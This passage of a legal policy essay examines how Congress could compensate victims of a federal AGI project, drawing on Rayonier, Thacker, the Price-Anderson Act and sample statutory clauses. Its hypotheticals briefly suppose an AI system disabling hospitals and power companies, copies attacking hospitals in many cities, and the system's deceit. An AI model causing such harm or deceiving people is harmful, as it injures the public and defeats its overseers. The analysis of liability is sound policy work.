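Fairness can justify paying victims even if liability has no deterrent effect. In *Rayonier* (1957), landowners accused the Forest Service of carelessly letting a fire in Washington State smolder until wind spread it to their property. The government warned that liability for firefighting would burden the Treasury. Justice Black answered that taxpayers can easily share a loss that might ruin one person, and Stewart later quoted this answer in *Nelms*. Congress could reasonably find it unfair to leave the loss with that person when the public as a whole benefits from the government's work.

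*Rayonier* concerned negligence, but this reasoning also applies to harm that nobody could have prevented. The public would get the benefits of a national AGI project whether or not its staff were careful. Even a $40 billion loss would cost about $120 per person nationwide, while a family that lost its house and main earner might never recover.

Rosenthal replies that taxpayers are not to blame for officials' mistakes, and that paying for those mistakes takes money from people who depend on public services. Taxpayers are innocent, but so are the victims, and somebody has to bear the loss.

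A more practical objection is that the cost of accepting strict liability has no obvious limit. AI systems can act in many places at once, so unlimited liability could commit the Treasury to paying more than Congress would knowingly approve. A cap limits the cost but leaves some victims only partly compensated.

Opponents could also argue that liability would slow urgent security work, such as testing a system before a foreign rival has one. But if officials hardly respond to damages, damages will not slow them much. Officials might lose more time to testifying and preparing for lawsuits. Strict liability would reduce that burden because, as Stewart pointed out in *Nelms*, the judge would not have to review anyone's decisions.

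Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe, one that destroyed humanity or its future. A compensation law is useful for disasters that would ruin their victims but leave the country able to pay.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress has already accepted wider liability for some federal work. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplied the fertilizer specifications used before the Texas City explosion, now sells electricity to more than nine million people. The 1933 statute that created it lets it "sue and be sued." Congress later excluded the TVA from the FTCA, so the discretionary-function exception does not apply to it.

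The Supreme Court case *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019) began when a cable failed while TVA workers were replacing a power line, and the line fell into the Tennessee River. Several hours later, as the workers began to raise the line, Gary Thacker drove his boat into it at high speed. He was seriously injured and his passenger died. He sued the TVA for carelessness in installing the line and warning boaters. The lower courts dismissed his suit because the workers' actions had involved choices.

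Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected that reasoning. When the TVA acts as a power company, it is as liable for its "choices and judgments" as a private company would be. When it uses powers that private parties typically lack, such as condemning land, it may be immune, but only if the suit would gravely interfere with its use of those powers. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test.

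The government argued that letting judges review the TVA's discretionary decisions would violate the separation of powers. Kagan answered that Congress decides how much immunity a federal corporation has, and the government's lawyer conceded that Congress could waive immunity for discretionary decisions. Congress could therefore waive it for an AGI project's discretionary decisions too.

A similar clause would help some victims of the New York blackout, the hypothetical disaster in which a federal AGI system disables hospitals and power companies. They could argue that testing an advanced model is commercial work, since private companies do it too. The government would have a better argument for immunity if the system was meant for military use. *Thacker* does not settle which description would apply, so Congress should specify which one does.

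The clause would not itself create strict liability, so victims would depend on state law treating AI development as abnormally dangerous. The TVA can pay judgments from more than $10 billion in annual revenue, but an AGI project might have no revenue. Congress would also have to exclude the project from the FTCA, which overrides most other agencies' "sue and be sued" clauses for tort claims.

### The Price-Anderson Act

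Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make money available after nuclear accidents and to encourage companies to build reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits its limit on liability with helping to attract private investment. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.)

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money builds up after an accident at a large commercial reactor:

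1. The site's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 large reactors then share further damages equally, up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total.
3. A possible 5 percent surcharge on those contributions brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

The industry owes nothing beyond that. No accident has exhausted the first layer. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island led to payments of about $71 million in current dollars.

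Victims of the worst nuclear accidents do not have to prove fault. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* allows insurance policies and indemnity agreements to waive defenses based on fault, governmental immunity and some time limits after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," meaning a severe radioactive release. The standard agreements in the eCFR include these waivers. But the NRC decides which accidents qualify, and it found that Three Mile Island did not.

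If damages exceed the cap, Congress promises to review the accident and do whatever it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation." The President must propose at least one compensation plan within 90 days after a court finds that the cap may be too low. The Senate has special procedures to keep a committee from blocking the plan. This process gives victims some political leverage, but Congress doesn't have to approve any plan, so victims have no right to compensation above the cap.

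The Act also covers contractors that run Department of Energy nuclear sites, and the department promises to pay their liability up to $16.6 billion per accident. So Congress has already accepted something close to strict liability for one dangerous government program, although victims file their claims against the contractors. The Department of Energy (2023) says this indemnity protects the public, supports safety and is cost-effective. Critics of the Act complain that its liability limits for commercial reactors subsidize nuclear power by sparing reactor owners the full cost of a major accident.

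Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for private AI companies. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the largest losses. He thinks the model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation. Compensation probably should be the main purpose for a government project, so his objection is weaker there.

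*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) is more favorable to the nuclear model. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic accidents and serious near misses, up to a cap, and require them to carry insurance. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and he expects AI insurers to monitor developers too. A federal project that insured itself would lose that outside monitoring. Congress could require it to buy a first layer of private insurance, though the inspectors would need security clearances.

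### Dividing $40 billion in losses

Suppose an AGI project causes $40 billion in valid claims: $10 billion for deaths, $5 billion for injuries and $25 billion for property damage. Suppose also that Congress has capped payments at $16.3 billion, the current limit for a reactor accident.

If all claimants receive the same proportion, each gets about 41 cents on the dollar. If the law puts deaths and injuries first, those claims use $15 billion, and the remaining $1.3 billion covers about 5 cents on the dollar of property claims.

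| Claimant | Loss | Payment if all share equally | Payment if deaths and injuries come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of a person killed | $5 million | About $2.04 million | $5 million |
| Injured person | $250,000 | About $102,000 | $250,000 |
| Homeowner | $300,000 | About $122,000 | $15,600 |

Either way, $23.7 billion remains unpaid unless Congress acts. Barring insurers from claiming, as Congress did after Texas City, would leave more of the fund for owners with uninsured losses. If insurance had already covered $10 billion of the property damage, those owners would receive nearly 9 cents on the dollar instead of 5.

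Payment could also be slow. Reactor owners together pay at most about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years unless Congress advanced the money. Under Price-Anderson, once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, it must approve any payments beyond the first 15 percent of the cap, which here would be about $2.4 billion. The court can also reserve money for illnesses that appear later. Reserving a tenth of the fund would reduce the equal share from about 41 cents on the dollar to 37.

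An AGI law would not need to copy the payment schedule, because the Treasury could pay at once. It also could not easily copy the industry pool, because there might be few private developers comparable to a national project, and they would object to paying for a government competitor's mistakes.

### How Congress could write the law

The wording of a few clauses would determine most of what victims received. The plain-language samples below show what Congress would have to decide.

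> People harmed by the project's AI system may claim only against the United States, even if a contractor ran the system.

With this clause, victims would not have to identify the right defendant or overcome the contractor's defenses. Congress used similar arrangements for the swine flu vaccine and for nuclear weapons tests. The test victims were left with only claims under the FTCA, so the clause would be harmful without the next two. To keep contractors careful, the project could fine them for breaking safety rules, as the Department of Energy can at its nuclear sites.

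> The United States must pay for any death, injury or property damage that the system causes, even if everyone was careful.

Accepting strict liability would reverse *Nelms* for the project. A more cautious law would keep the fault requirement but make the government prove that it had been careful whenever the system plainly malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could adopt this rule for private developers. It would help victims less than strict liability, because the government could still win by showing that its precautions were reasonable.

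Congress would also have to decide whether to cover harm caused by criminals who steal the system, and whether to pay for purely financial losses. Paying every business that lost sales could exhaust the fund. Congress could instead cover financial losses only when the system did something that would be fraud or theft if a person did it. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar approach for negligence claims.

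> The exceptions for discretionary functions and intentional torts do not apply. The exception for combatant activities applies only to harm in the area of fighting.

Without the first sentence, the government could still argue that a claim was based on a policy decision or on the system's deceit. The second sentence would protect battlefield decisions but allow claims if a cyberweapon spread to hospitals in New York.

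> A claimant must show that the system was at least as likely as not to have caused the harm. If the project did not keep complete records, the court presumes that the system caused the harm.

The first sentence borrows the Camp Lejeune standard. The second addresses Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from looking for harm. Under it, a project that kept poor records would find it harder to defend itself. Some harm would still be too indirect to trace. If the project led a rival to rush out an unsafe system, people hurt by that system would probably have no claim against the United States.

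> People harmed in other countries may claim on the same terms, under American law. Service members may also claim, but any benefits they receive for the same harm reduce their compensation.

In the blackout, this would give claims to the 50 families in Ontario and the families of the 30 service members. Using American law avoids the main reason Congress gave in 1946 for excluding foreign claims. If Congress worried about the cost, it could set a lower cap for people abroad, but their governments might object. Strict liability also weakens the usual argument for the *Feres* doctrine, because a judge would not have to decide whether an officer's order was reasonable.

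> A judge may inspect secret records in private to decide whether the system caused the harm. If the government refuses inspection, the judge must treat causation as proved.

Strict liability would make many secret records irrelevant, because victims would not have to prove who broke which rule. They might still need the system's logs to prove causation. Under a strict liability clause, the government could protect a secret by paying the claim. The widows in *Reynolds* had no assurance of payment after the Supreme Court ruled against them.

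> Payments for one event may not exceed $100 billion unless Congress approves more. Claims for death and injury come first.

The law would need to define an event. The Congressional Research Service calculates a combined limit of $47.8 billion for an accident involving three reactors at one site, because each reactor adds to the total. If copies of one AI system attacked hospitals in 50 cities, the government would want to count the attacks as one event, while the victims would want to count them as 50. The $100 billion figure is an illustration. For comparison, damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion. Trout doubts that raising a private developer's cap far above $200 billion would lead it to take more care, but a higher cap would still help pay victims.

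> The project must pay the first $100 million of each loss from its own budget. The Treasury must pay the rest without waiting for a new vote in Congress.

The first sentence would give the project's managers some financial reason to prevent accidents. The second would mean victims didn't have to wait for a relief act. A later Congress could still try to repeal the promise after a disaster, as Parliament did with the Burmah Oil claims. Putting money in a trust for victims before the project began would make repeal harder, at least for the amount in the trust.
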